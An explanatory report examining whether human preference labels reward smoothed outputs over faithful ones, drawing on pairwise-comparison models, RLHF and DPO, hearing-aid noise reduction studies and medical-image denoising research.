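# Do human preference labels reward smooth outputs over faithful ones?

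## What preference labels record, and what smooth and faithful mean

A human preference label records which of two outputs a person picked. The outputs may be two versions of a scan, a recording or a photograph, or two answers to the same question. Researchers collect these labels to measure quality when they have no formula for it, and AI developers use them to train models, a practice called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Both groups usually assume that people pick the better output. That assumption is in doubt when the output people pick is cleaner but has lost more of the original.

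Noise here means variation in an output that does not come from the thing in front of the camera, and smoothing means processing that removes noise and, beyond some strength, real detail with it. *Mathematical framework for perception-driven parameter choice in image denoising* (Isoranta, Blåsten and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which the same photograph was smoothed at many different strengths and participants saw pairs of the results side by side on a screen. A lightly smoothed picture stays grainy, while a heavily smoothed one loses fine texture along with the grain and looks blurred. Participants said whether the two pictures had the same or different levels of noise, so the study did not record which picture they preferred. If they had been required to choose the picture they preferred, each trial would have been a forced-choice comparison and each click a preference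 label.

### From choices to scores

Forced choice has a practical advantage over asking for marks out of ten. Webb and Picinali (2025) point out in *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation* that people use rating scales differently in listening tests. People choosing between two sounds don't have to agree on what a seven means. The drawback is that comparing every pair of n recordings takes n(n−1)/2 trials, or 496 for 32 recordings.

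A single choice also says nothing about how much better the winner was. To get magnitudes out of choices one needs a model of the person choosing, and the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), supplied one. He started from the fact that people are inconsistent: the same observer, given the same pair twice, does not always give the same answer. Each specimen (his examples included handwriting and children's drawings) evokes an impression of quality that fluctuates from one occasion to the next, and the observer picks whichever impression happens to be higher. Thurstone spaced the scale so that these fluctuations follow a normal curve. In his simplest case, where all specimens fluctuate equally, the distance between two of them is

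S₁ − S₂ = 1.4142 × x₁₂

where x₁₂ is the point on the standard normal curve that matches the proportion of choices for specimen 1. An even split gives a distance of zero. If 73% choose specimen 1, the distance is about 0.87, in units of the spread of impressions that one specimen evokes.

The model that R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry published in 1952 does the same job with a logistic curve, and it is the one AI developers normally use:

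p(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u_A − u_B)))

Here u is an output's utility, or score. If the two outputs have equal scores, A has a 50% chance of winning. That chance rises to 73% if A's score is higher by 1, 88% if it is higher by 2, and 98% if it is higher by 4. Only the gap matters, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the probabilities, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes.

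Neither model has a term for the original photograph or recording. In *The Measurement of Value*, Thurstone described his law as "entirely independent of any physical measurement" and its unit as "frankly subjective". A high score means that people often pick the output, but finding out whether they pick it because it is faithful requires a separate measurement.

What a preference label records depends heavily on the question raters answer. Thurstone's first requirement was to specify the attribute under comparison. Raters could order the same two photographs differently when asked "Which is noisier?", "Which do you like better?" or "Which is closer to the original?", and they can only guess at the last if they have never seen the original. Thurstone also allowed researchers to pool many people's judgments only if the group was not split by prejudices about particular elements of the specimen.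 If half the raters strongly dislike grain and the other half strongly dislike blur, their pooled choices between a grainy photograph and a blurry one will come out near 50%, which doesn't describe any rater's preference.

Forcing a choice also produces preference labels from people who have no preference. *Perceptual Differences and Preferences in Speech Enhancement* (2026), a listening test of software that cleans up recorded speech, included a "no preference" option, and listeners expressed a preference in only 68% of trials. A forced-choice test would have recorded a preference in the other 32% too. On average, listeners liked the output of one system, MambAttention, as much as the clean reference recording, although the reference is perfectly faithful by definition.

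In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many labels record no settled preference, because people make up an answer on the spot or interpret the question differently. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. When they removed the least consistent annotators from their data, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. But their evidence comes from judgments about values, and they accept that raters probably do have stable preferences where one output is clearly better. Choosing between grain and blur looks closer to that case, provided the difference is large enough to see. The difference needed varies by photograph. On a similarity index where 1 means identical, Isoranta and colleagues put the just noticeable difference at 0.984 for one photograph and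 0.956 for another, and they could not determine a value for a third.

### Three measures of fidelity

Fidelity is closeness to an original, by some stated measure. The measures fall into three kinds: closeness to a reference signal, performance on a task, and agreement with a source or with the facts.

Closeness to a reference is the most mechanical sense of "faithful". Root-mean-square error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared difference between output and reference pixels. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) puts the same error on a logarithmic scale, where higher is better. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small patches. All three require a reference, which is often a clean or high-quality version of the picture. *Fidelity-Constrained Anchoring for Black-Box Denoisers* (2026), however, defines fidelity as similarity between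 the denoised output and the noisy input, and proposes blending the two until the output is similar enough. By this definition, a program that returns its input unchanged has perfect fidelity, and any noise removal reduces it. The definition is reasonable for surveillance footage, where the worry is that software may add things the camera never recorded, but it can mean nearly the opposite of "faithful" in a paper that uses a clean reference.

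Task performance is how well someone can use the output to do a job, such as repeating the words in a recording or finding a lesion in a scan. Imaging researchers often use a model observer instead of a person. This is a program that classifies an image as having a lesion or not. A common score is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the observer ranks a scan with a lesion above one without. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

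An output can come closer to its reference without becoming more useful. *Need for Objective Task-based Evaluation of Deep Learning-Based Denoising Methods* (2023) tested a neural network that denoised heart scans made with SPECT, a technique that images a radioactive tracer in the body. RMSE and SSIM both improved significantly, but the model observer found defects no better than before. *Investigating the limited performance of a deep-learning-based SPECT denoising approach* (2022) reports that RMSE and SSIM improved while AUC, which measures defect detection, fell. It suggests that the network may act as a low-pass filter, which would suppress small defects along with other fine variation. In *Assessing the Impact of Deep Neural Network-based Image Denoising* (2021), adding layers to the denoising network improved RMSE and SSIM but made detection worse.

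Denoising does not always cause this loss. The 2021 study also found that denoising helped in one pairing of a shallow denoiser with a simple observer, and its detection task was much simpler than a radiologist's. In low-dose CT, *One Step Is Optimal* (2026) found that denoising lowered detectability in all 27 runs at the highest lesion contrast it tested, but the effect depended on contrast. These studies show that two measures of fidelity disagree, but they do not show which images people would have preferred.

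Researchers also can't reliably measure task performance by asking people about it. In *Covertly improving intelligibility with data-driven adaptations of speech timing* (2026), listeners sincerely rated sentences in which software had stretched certain words as more intelligible than the baseline, with an average of 8.18 against 7.63. But the stretching made the listeners get more words wrong.

For text, faithfulness can mean agreement with a source or with the facts. These can conflict, as when a summary silently corrects a mistake in an article and so agrees with the facts but not with its source. Popular opinion does not establish either kind of agreement. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give the example of a misconception that half the population believes. They write that a language model should be aware of the misconception, but that nobody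 wants it to assert the misconception in half its answers on the subject. But a rater who shares the false belief may well label the false answer as better. Text has no grain to remove, so calling an answer "smooth" is an analogy that needs its own argument.

An output can do well on one measure of fidelity and badly on another, so a claim that people prefer the less faithful version has to name the measure and, where there is one, the reference. In this report, "preference reversal" means that raters order two outputs opposite to their measured fidelity. Decision researchers have used the phrase since the 1970s for a different conflict, between two answers from the same people. In the experiments of Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), which a later section discusses further, people chose A over B but gave B the higher value on a numerical scale.

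### A worked example

A rater who is neither careless nor confused can still produce a reversal, as a small calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose a program smooths a picture with strength s, where 0 leaves it untouched and 1 removes all the noise and all the fine detail. Let the remaining noise be (1 − s)² and the lost detail be s². Their sum is the total error, which here measures distance from a clean reference. Now suppose noise bothers the rater three times as much as lost detail, so the rater's penalty is 3(1 − s)² + s².

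| Strength s | Noise left | Detail lost | Total error | Rater's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0000 | 0.0000 | 1.000 | 3.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.5625 | 0.0625 | 0.625 | 1.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 | 0.500 | 1.00 |
| 0.75 | 0.0625 | 0.5625 | 0.625 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.0000 | 1.0000 | 1.000 | 1.00 |

Total error is lowest at s = 0.5, where it is 0.50. The rater's cost is lowest at s = 0.75, where total error is 0.625. If utility is −4 times cost, the pictures at s = 0.5 and s = 0.75 have utilities of −4 and −3. With this gap of 1, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the less faithful picture a win rate of 73%. The multiplier of 4 represents how consistently the rater chooses the picture with the lower cost. With a multiplier of 1, the same tastes would produce a win rate of only 56%.

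Most of this rater's labels are good. The rater nearly always picks the picture at s = 0.5 over the untouched one, and it does have the lower total error. The problem arises past the optimum. The rater is equally likely to pick the picture at s = 0.5 or the one at s = 1 because their costs are equal, although the second has twice the total error. The pictures at s = 0.25 and s = 0.75 have the same total error, and the rater picks the smoother one 98% of the time. This is a strong preference for smoothness, but it doesn't favor a less faithful picture, because the two are equally faithful by this measure.

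The arithmetic does not inherently favour smoothness. For a rater who minds lost detail three times as much as noise, the best picture is the one at s = 0.25. That rater picks it over the one at 0.5 in the same 73% of comparisons, which is also a reversal, but towards the grainier picture. The choice of measure matters as much as the rater's tastes. For a task that depended on fine detail alone, the untouched picture would be the best of the five, and going from s = 0 to 0.5 would do harm even though it halves the total error.

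### How labels train a model

Labels enter training through a reward model, which learns to score any output. Developers show it pairs of outputs with the raters' choices and adjust it to reduce the loss −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where r is the score and σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry formula. The loss shrinks as the chosen output's score rises relative to the other's. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that fitting moves the model's predicted win probabilities towards the human win rates in the data. If raters pick the picture at s = 0.75 in 73% of its comparisons with the one at 0.5, a well-fitted reward model scores it one unit higher, and the extra smoothing comes from the labels.

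In preference optimisation, developers then train a second model, the one that produces the outputs, to earn high scores. They subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, because the reward model is reliable only for outputs like those it learned from. The aim is to maximise the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones. Rafailov and colleagues give the exact solution:

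new probability = old probability × exp(reward/β) / Z

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities for a given prompt add up to 1. In other words, the new probability is proportional to the old one times exp(reward/β). A large β keeps the model near its starting point. As β approaches zero, the model concentrates on the highest-scoring outputs among those the starting model could produce at all, a limit that *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) derives. Actual training only approximates this solution. Developers use the same penalised objective for language models and for image generators.

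Some methods do not use a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, rearranges the formula so that developers can fit the new model directly to the labels. It has the same objective and uses the same choices, so leaving out the reward model does not remove any preference for smoothness in the labels.

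## Listeners who choose noise reduction that costs them words

Hearing-aid research is a good way to test whether people will give up part of a signal to get rid of noise, because researchers can measure both speech understanding and preference in the same person. They play sentences in noise, count the words the listener repeats correctly, and then ask which version of the sound the listener prefers.

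Listeners' preferences often conflict with how well they understand speech. *A review of auditory processing and cognitive change during normal ageing* (Windle, Dillon and Heinrich, 2023) cites a meta-analysis in which noise reduction moderately improved sound quality and comfort but did not consistently help people understand speech. The review adds that strong noise reduction probably makes speech harder to understand for some older adults, and that some users prefer it anyway.

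### How noise reduction damages speech

A hearing aid's microphone picks up speech and noise as one mixed sound. The processor cuts this sound into short segments and frequency bands, estimates how much of each piece is speech, and lowers the gain (the amplification) where noise dominates. Reinten, de Ronde-Brons and colleagues (2023), in *Individual Listener Preference for Strength of Single-Microphone Noise-Reduction*, used segments of 20 milliseconds and 15 frequency channels. Their gain for each piece was

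G = (SNR / (1 + SNR))^β

where SNR is the estimated ratio of speech to noise and β sets the strength. If speech and noise are equally strong, the gain is 0.5 when β is 1 and 0.25 when β is 2. If the noise is ten times as strong as the speech, the gain falls to 0.09 and 0.008.

The gain applies to everything in the piece, including the speech, so turning down a clatter of plates also turns down a faint consonant that coincides with it. The processor also estimates the noise imperfectly, so it sometimes turns down pieces that are mostly speech. The constant changes of gain can be audible too. Stronger settings remove more noise but do more of this damage.

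### Sixty listeners in a simulated cafeteria

*Relating hearing loss and executive functions to hearing aid users' preference* (Neher, 2014) tested 60 experienced hearing-aid users aged 60 to 82. They listened through headphones to a simulation of a busy cafeteria, with one person speaking from a metre in front of them.

The noise reduction in this experiment compared the sound at the two ears. A nearby voice reaches both ears in similar form, but diffuse room noise does not. The software estimated this similarity, called coherence, on a scale from 0 to 1 in each of 12 frequency bands, and raised it to a power α to get the gain. Neher used α = 0 (no reduction), 0.75 (moderate) and 2 (strong). At a coherence of 0.5, the gain is 0.59 with the moderate setting and 0.25 with the strong one. Most of the effect was above about 1 kHz, because lower sounds bend around the head and reach both ears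 in similar form wherever they come from.

Neher combined each strength with ordinary microphones and with directional ones, which favour sound from the front, for a total of six conditions. To measure recognition, he had listeners repeat five-word sentences such as "Thomas has two large flowers". The speech was either 4 decibels quieter than the noise (−4 dB) or equally loud (0 dB). To measure preference, he had them compare the conditions in pairs at these two levels and at an easier one, with the speech 4 dB louder than the noise.

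Strong noise reduction lowered recognition by about 7 rationalised arcsine units, averaged over the two noise levels, with either ordinary or directional microphones. Moderate noise reduction had no significant effect with ordinary microphones and lowered recognition by about 1.5 units with directional ones.

The unit is a way of stretching percentage scores near the ends of the scale, where they bunch together and vary less than they do in the middle. For X words correct out of N, the score is

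(146/π) × [arcsin √(X/(N+1)) + arcsin √((X+1)/(N+1))] − 23

On a list of 100 words, the length of Neher's lists, getting 50 words correct gives a score of 50 and getting 57 correct gives 56.5, so 7 units near the middle of the scale is about seven words. Near the top, 7 units is fewer words, because going from 90 to 95 correct adds 8.6 units.

Neher also measured damage to the speech with the Hearing-Aid Speech Quality Index, which runs from 0 (very low fidelity) to 1 (perfect fidelity). It averaged 0.85 for moderate reduction and 0.65 for strong. The reference was the same speech without noise reduction, so leaving the noise reduction off scores 1 by definition, however noisy the cafeteria. The index gives no credit for removing noise. A separate calculation of the signal-to-noise ratio, which gave more weight to the frequencies that matter most for speech, did give that credit, and by this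 measure strong reduction came out ahead. These are the results with ordinary microphones:

| Speech level relative to noise | Gain in signal-to-noise ratio, moderate / strong | Fidelity index, moderate / strong | Order of preference | Recognition tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 dB | 1.0 / 1.5 dB | 0.82 / 0.59 | moderate, strong, none | yes |
| 0 dB | 1.7 / 2.8 dB | 0.84 / 0.64 | much the same | yes |
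| 4 dB | 2.3 / 3.8 dB | 0.86 / 0.68 | moderate and strong level | no |

At −4 dB with ordinary microphones, listeners significantly preferred strong noise reduction to none, although it lowered both their word recognition and the fidelity of the speech. With directional microphones, which had already removed some of the noise, they showed no significant preference between the two.

The listeners' other choices fit the measurements better. They liked moderate noise reduction best overall, and with ordinary microphones it didn't measurably reduce their word recognition. At every noise level, they also strongly preferred the directional microphones, which reduced the noise and raised recognition by about 25 units.

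At 4 dB, listeners liked strong noise reduction as much as moderate. Neher's explanation is that the processing removes more noise and does less damage when there is less noise to begin with. This is not clear evidence of a second reversal, because nobody measured recognition at 4 dB, and the loss of words may have been smaller there.

The reversal at −4 dB needs some caution too. The loss of 7 units is an average over two noise levels. At 0 dB with ordinary microphones, strong reduction lowered word recognition by 7.6 units for listeners who did worse on a test of working memory and by 11.2 for those who did better, so the loss at −4 dB was probably smaller than the average, perhaps 5 or 6 units. The preference scores count a setting's wins against all five alternatives, not just against no reduction. In earlier work with the same kind of processing, Neher and his co-workers also found that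 preferences were rather poorly reproducible at −4 dB and more stable at 0 and 4 dB. But Neher describes the pattern of preferences at 0 dB as very similar to that at −4 dB, and listeners also recognized fewer words with strong reduction at 0 dB, so the −4 dB choices are not the only evidence that preference and recognition conflict.

### An earlier result that did not repeat

Before the 2014 experiment, the same group ran two others, which Neher summarises. Both used the same noise reduction and divided older listeners into four groups by hearing loss and by reading span, a test of working memory in which people judge whether sentences make sense and later recall words from them. Listeners with shorter reading spans, unlike those with longer spans, preferred strong reduction to moderate even though they recognised fewer words with it.

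This would be a more striking reversal than the one at −4 dB, because the alternative setting also removed noise. But reading span had no effect on preference among the 60 new participants, whose scores were very similar to those of the earlier group. Neher suggests that the studies' results may differ because of who happened to take part.

Hearing loss predicted preference better. At 4 dB, listeners with greater loss liked strong reduction more, and disliked having none more, than listeners with milder loss. Yet they did not understand speech better with strong reduction. With directional microphones, it lowered their speech scores by 10.0 units, compared with 7.3 for listeners with milder loss. Listeners who scored poorly on a visual test of attention and mental flexibility also tended to like strong reduction more, but only with ordinary microphones. Listeners with both greater hearing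 loss and lower scores on this test were the only subgroup that significantly preferred strong reduction to moderate, and only at 4 dB with ordinary microphones. Hearing loss explained only about 11% of the variation in preference at 0 and 4 dB, and the visual test about 6%.

### Tolerance for noise and tolerance for distortion

In an ordinary hearing aid, stronger noise reduction lowers the noise but also raises the distortion, so the listeners who prefer it may strongly dislike noise or may just not mind distortion. Reinten and colleagues found a way to vary noise and distortion separately.

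They first ran their software on sentences in steady noise, with the maximum reduction set to 6, 12, 18 or 24 dB, and saved the gains. For one set of recordings, they remixed the original speech and noise, lowering the noise as much as the software would have, without applying the gains. These recordings differed in noise and had no distortion. For another set, they adjusted the levels of speech and noise before applying the saved gains, so that the noise always came out as low as at the strongest setting. These differed only in distortion. A third set had ordinary noise reduction, with both effects. They also matched the overall level of the recordings so that people would not pick one just because it was louder.

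Twelve people with mild to moderate hearing loss each made 198 comparisons. All preferred less noise, and by similar amounts. Their reactions to distortion varied much more. For three listeners, preference dropped quickly as distortion increased, while for four it barely changed. With ordinary noise reduction, seven of the twelve liked the sound more as the reduction increased, up to the maximum of 24 dB.

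The seven still cared about quality, and would have chosen speech that was both quiet and undistorted if they could. For most listeners, recordings with only one of the two faults scored about ten times as high as recordings with ordinary noise reduction, which in the Bradley–Terry model corresponds to being preferred 91% of the time. The study did not test word recognition, so it cannot show whether the seven lost any words at the setting they liked best.

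People seem to choose strong noise reduction even when they can hear the distortion it causes. In earlier work that Reinten and colleagues describe, every participant preferred a setting stronger than the one at which they could detect distortion. Listeners with hearing loss preferred 11.9 dB on average, but could detect distortion at an average of 6.7 dB. Experience with hearing aids may also matter. All six people whom the researchers classed as tolerant of distortion had worn hearing aids for more than five years, while all but one of the others had worn them for less time or not at all. Twelve people are too few to establish this, and people who mind distortion may be slower to take up hearing aids.

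In *Preferred Strength of Noise Reduction for Normally Hearing and Hearing-Impaired Listeners*, Houben, Reinten and colleagues (2023) looked at how such preferences are distributed. They tested ten people with normal hearing, ten with mild hearing loss and ten with moderate loss on ten strengths of noise reduction from 0 to 18 dB, with speech 5 dB louder than background babble. The median preferred strength was 8.2 dB for normal hearing, 11.6 dB for mild loss and 15.7 dB for moderate loss, although only the difference between the normal-hearing and moderate-loss groups was significant.

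Ignoring hearing loss, the researchers grouped people by their choices and found three groups. Six people wanted no reduction. The other 24 split into one group that wanted about 11 dB and another that wanted 18 dB, the most on offer. Each of the three groups included at least one person with moderate hearing loss, so a clinician could not have reliably predicted someone's preference from an audiogram (the standard chart of hearing loss). Houben and colleagues acknowledge that the number of groups could change with the range of settings; a stronger option might have produced a fourth.

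A majority vote among these 30 people would favour noise reduction, which would be wrong for six of them. The average preferred strength would suit the middle group but not the other two. Thurstone's warning about pooling the judgments of a divided group applies almost exactly here. Clinicians rarely ask listeners what they prefer. In a survey that Houben and colleagues cite, 58% of 251 audiologists used the manufacturer's default settings for noise reduction and 38% relied on their own expertise. Yet about 15 comparisons, which take five to ten minutes, were enough to place most people with clear preferences in the right group.

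Houben, Dijkstra and Dreschler (2012), in *The influence of noise type on the preferred setting of a noise reduction algorithm*, found that even one person's preferred strength of noise reduction (NR) changed between steady noise, party babble and traffic. Still, enough people in Neher's earlier studies had firm tastes for Neher and Wagener (2016) to recruit 14 "NR lovers" and 13 "NR haters" for a follow-up, *Investigating Differences in Preferred Noise Reduction Strength Among Hearing Aid Users*.

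### Noise reduction without a measured cost

Some listeners prefer noise reduction that does not measurably reduce how well they understand speech. Picou, Branscome and colleagues (2026), in *Do Adolescent Hearing Aid Users Prefer Digital Noise Reduction to Be Activated?*, tested 15 hearing-aid users aged 10 to 17 with commercial hearing aids. The noise reduction lowered sound from behind the wearer and left speech from in front unchanged. In a double-blind comparison in a noisy laboratory, 12 of the 15 preferred it on, seven at the strong setting and five at the weak one. Two preferred it off and one had no preference. The setting did not significantly change how loud the speech had to be, relative to the noise, for participants to repeat half the sentences correctly.

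The 80% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers compared it with an even split, but two of the three settings were active, so people choosing at random would pick an active one two-thirds of the time. At that rate, 12 or more out of 15 would do so in about one in five experiments. A separate task provides better evidence. Participants set the strength with a slider in a smartphone app, where 57% or less meant off. The average setting was 71% on the first laboratory visit and 78% on the second, both significantly above off.

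Participants did not show the same preference at home. They wore the hearing aids for a week and saved the slider setting they liked in noisy places, and the average setting, 60%, was not significantly different from off. The data are too limited to conclude that participants do not want noise reduction in daily life. Four participants had no saved setting, and all four had preferred noise reduction in the laboratory. Others used the app only once or twice, or may not have been anywhere very noisy. Sonova, which makes the hearing aids under the Phonak brand, supported the research.

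### When a clean original is on offer

In all these experiments, listeners heard either noise or the effects of removing it. The crowdsourced test in *Perceptual Differences and Preferences in Speech Enhancement* also included clean original recordings, which had neither. Its 92 volunteers, who had no known hearing impairment, compared four systems with each other and with the originals. They preferred the originals to MP-SENet, MeanFlowSE and StoRM, while MambAttention tied with the originals.

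People could hear some difference despite the tie. In a separate part of the test, they heard three recordings, two of them identical, and had to pick the odd one out. They were right 70% of the time across all pairs, where guessing would give 33%. On average, they could also tell MambAttention's output from the originals more often than chance, but they showed no overall preference for either.

When listeners in the study chose between two processed recordings, they also tended to prefer the one closer to the clean original, though with many exceptions. Their preferences had a rank correlation of 0.47 with the signal-to-distortion ratio, which measures this closeness. A rank correlation of 0 means no relation, and 1 means perfect agreement in order.

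This result does not contradict Neher's, because the noisy recording was not among the options. Listeners could choose the clean original and avoid noise without losing any words. The test is evidence against the idea that people like the sound of processing for its own sake, since none of the four systems beat the originals. The listeners' hearing also differed between the studies. Neher's listeners were older and had hearing loss, which in his data and Houben's was associated with a preference for stronger noise reduction.

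### Is it a mistake to choose comfort?

Listeners' choices depend a lot on the question they are asked. Reinten and colleagues, like Houben and colleagues, asked people to imagine listening to the sounds all day and to say which they would prefer for prolonged listening. The question in the crowdsourced test was about everyday listening, and Picou and colleagues asked which setting made it easier to listen to the sentences. None of these questions was about which version let people understand more words. Someone who expects to listen all day can reasonably choose the quieter version and miss an occasional word, and a label that records this choice is a correct answer to the question they were asked.

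Comfort explains the choices in Neher's study less easily. He asked people to imagine being in the cafeteria and wanting to communicate with the speaker, and then to choose the setting they preferred overall, paying attention to both the speech and the noise. Someone who wants to communicate presumably wants to hear the words. But he did not tell people how much weight to give a lost word compared with the noise. He also used sentences that deliberately gave few clues from context, so that people could not guess a word they had missed. In a real conversation they often could, so losing seven words in a hundred might take away less of the meaning.

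The listeners may also not have known that they were losing words. They chose in unscored trials, separate from the word test, and the recordings played in a loop, so a word they missed the first time might have become clear on the third. The speech-timing experiment in the previous section shows that people can sincerely rate a version as more intelligible when they get more of its words wrong. If something similar happened in the cafeteria, some of the listeners who chose strong reduction made a mistake by their own standards. Neher's data cannot separate them from listeners who noticed the loss and accepted it. Asking listeners to estimate how many words they had understood, alongside the preference question, would have helped to tell the two groups apart.

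Comfort is part of a hearing aid's benefit to the wearer. Windle and colleagues include measured performance, perceived benefit, preference and willingness to keep using the device among the goals of a fitting, since an aid only helps if it is worn. They suggest moderate noise reduction as the usual setting, with a stronger programme for those who want it in some situations. A clinician who follows a patient's choices in this way is using them as evidence of what the patient prefers. An engineer would be wrong to treat the same choices as proof that strong noise reduction makes speech clearer, since listeners in Neher's experiment missed about seven more words in every hundred with it.

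## Image preference and lesion detection in medical scans

Giving up some accuracy for comfort is much harder to justify for a radiologist looking for tumours than for a hearing-aid user who misses a few words, because the purpose of the scan is to find what is there. Researchers can ask a radiologist which of two scans looks better and count how many lesions (areas of abnormal tissue) the radiologist finds in each. Many studies do only one of these, so the few that do both are especially useful.

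### Why a lower dose means more noise

An X-ray image records how many photons reach each part of a detector. Photons arrive at random, so if a spot should receive N of them on average, the count in a single exposure will typically be off by about √N, which is 1/√N as a share of the signal. Cohen, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *WE‐UNet*, used this randomness to simulate low-dose chest X-rays. They assumed that the brightest parts of a full-dose image receive 5,000 photons, which gives an error of 1.4%. Cutting the dose by 90% leaves 500 photons and an error of 4.5%. Halving this relative error takes four times the dose.

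Hospitals keep radiation doses low because radiation slightly raises a patient's risk of cancer. The dose is a greater concern in computed tomography (CT), which combines X-ray measurements from many angles into cross-sections of the body and delivers far more radiation than a single chest X-ray. Lower doses make the images noisier, and noise does the most harm when a lesion is nearly as dense as the tissue around it. CT expresses density in Hounsfield units (HU), with water at 0 and air at −1,000. A liver lesion may be only a few tens of HU darker than its surroundings, while the noise in an ordinary liver scan is around 10 HU.

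### How reconstruction removes noise

The scanner's computer reconstructs the cross-sections from the raw measurements. Filtered back projection, the dominant method from the early 1970s, sharpens the measurements from each angle and spreads them back across the image along the paths the X-rays took. Structures appear where the measurements from different angles reinforce each other. The method is fast, but noise in the measurements also appears in the image.

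Iterative reconstruction starts with a draft image, calculates what the scanner would have measured if the draft were correct, compares this with the real measurements, and adjusts the draft. It repeats these steps, using a statistical model of the noise to discourage grain. Szczykutowicz, Nett and colleagues (2021) recall in *Protocol Optimization Considerations for Implementing Deep Learning CT Reconstruction* that when such methods came on the market in 2009, researchers reported noise reductions of about 75% in water-filled phantoms (test objects that stand in for a patient). Radiologists then tried large dose reductions on patients. The first results for blood vessels were promising, but lesions became harder to detect in routine abdominal scans.

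Deep-learning reconstruction uses a neural network trained to turn noisy scans into cleaner ones. According to *First Results of a New Deep Learning Reconstruction Algorithm on Image Quality*, GE Healthcare trained its TrueFidelity system on high-quality filtered back projection images, while Canon trained its AiCE system on high-quality iterative reconstructions. Both networks learned to imitate another reconstruction method because there are no perfect images of a patient's anatomy to train on.

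Whether removing noise helps depends on the size of the lesion. Suppose the noise is 15 HU and independent from pixel to pixel, and a program replaces each pixel with the average of the three-by-three block around it. The noise falls to 5 HU. At the centre of a large lesion 30 HU darker than the liver, the contrast stays at 30 HU, so the contrast-to-noise ratio rises from 2 to 6. Averaging a one-pixel lesion of the same contrast with its eight normal neighbours leaves it only 3.3 HU darker than the liver, so its ratio falls from 2 to 0.67. Modern methods are much better than this at telling lesions from noise, but they still have to classify a small dark spot as one or the other.

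### Measuring whether people can find lesions

Low-contrast detectability is how reliably people can tell that a faint lesion is present. Researchers can measure it with the same kind of trial as a preference test, but with a question that has a right answer instead of asking which scan looks better. Njølstad, Jensen and colleagues (2022), in *Low-contrast detectability and potential for radiation dose reduction*, showed readers two crops of a CT image side by side, one with lesions and one without, and asked which was more likely to contain them. Detectability was the share of correct choices, so guessing would score 50%.

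The other common measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, the AUC of the first section. Readers look at one image at a time and give a score for how sure they are that it contains a lesion. The researcher then picks a cut-off, treats every score at or above it as a "yes", and calculates two figures: the share of images with lesions that got a "yes", and the share without lesions that did. Repeating this for every cut-off gives the points of the curve. Here is an invented example with ten images of each kind and scores from 1 to 5:

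| Cut-off | "Yes" to images with a lesion | "Yes" to images without one |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| 4 | 7 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| 3 | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| 2 | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| 1 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Joining the points with straight lines gives an area under the ROC curve of 0.765, so an image with a lesion scores higher than one without a lesion 76.5% of the time, counting ties as half. The area does not depend on how readily a reader says "yes", which is its main advantage over a count of lesions found.

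### A physician who preferred denoised scans to full-dose ones

The most striking preference for denoised scans comes from bone scintigraphy. A physician injects a radioactive tracer that collects in bone, and a camera counts the gamma rays that leave the body. A smaller dose or a shorter exposure yields fewer counts, which makes the picture grainier. To simulate lower doses, Bouzianis, Stathopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Dose Reduction in Scintigraphic Imaging Through Enhanced Convolutional Autoencoder-Based Denoising*, scanned the pelvis and thorax of 105 patients for 30% to 90% of the normal time as well as for the full time. They trained a network to turn the short-exposure images into full-exposure ones.

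In a blind test, a nuclear medicine physician compared the network's output with the full-dose scan and picked the image with the better overall quality. The physician chose the denoised image in 90.48% of comparisons for the pelvis at 50% of the dose, and in 81% for the thorax at 70% of the dose.

These percentages come from a small number of choices by one physician, who judged 147 pairs per region across seven dose levels, or 21 per level. So 90.48% is 19 out of 21, and 81% is 17 out of 21. The physician preferred the denoised images in 66% of pairs overall and in 61% at doses between 30% and 70%. Without the two results above, the 61% drops to about 55%, close to an even split. The study's two other physicians, who scored images on scales from 1 to 5, did not always favor the denoised ones. At 30% of the dose, they gave the denoised thorax images an average of 3.56 and the full-dose ones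 3.89, but for the pelvis they scored the denoised images higher, 3.77 to 3.61.

The network learned to reproduce the full-dose scan, which was also the reference for measuring fidelity, so anyone who prefers the network's output to the full-dose scan is choosing the less faithful image by this measure. At half the dose, the denoised pelvis images had an average structural similarity of 0.941 to the full-dose images, where 1 means identical.

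But full-dose bone scans are noisy too. Suppose one pixel should record 100 counts on average, but in any particular full-dose scan is typically off by about 10. A network cannot predict noise that is absent from its input, so it keeps its average squared error low by aiming for 100. Its output would then be about 10 counts from the full-dose reference but much closer to the true average. A physician who preferred that output would be choosing the more accurate image, even though the fidelity measure would count its difference from the reference as error.

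The same kind of training can also remove real details. If the input leaves it unclear whether a fine detail is there, the safest guess is again an average, which looks like a blur. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Wavelet subband-specific learning for low-dose computed tomography denoising* by training two networks in two ways. Training them to minimise pixel error gave peak signal-to-noise ratios of 39.7 and 39.9, but the images looked too smooth. Training them to match how real CT images look made edges sharper but lowered the ratios to 37.7 and 38.9. Kim and colleagues consider the blurred images unsuitable for diagnosis. However, a lower ratio does not guarantee more visible detail. They also show a network with a ratio of 37.4 that left so much noise that structures were harder to see than in a blurrier image.

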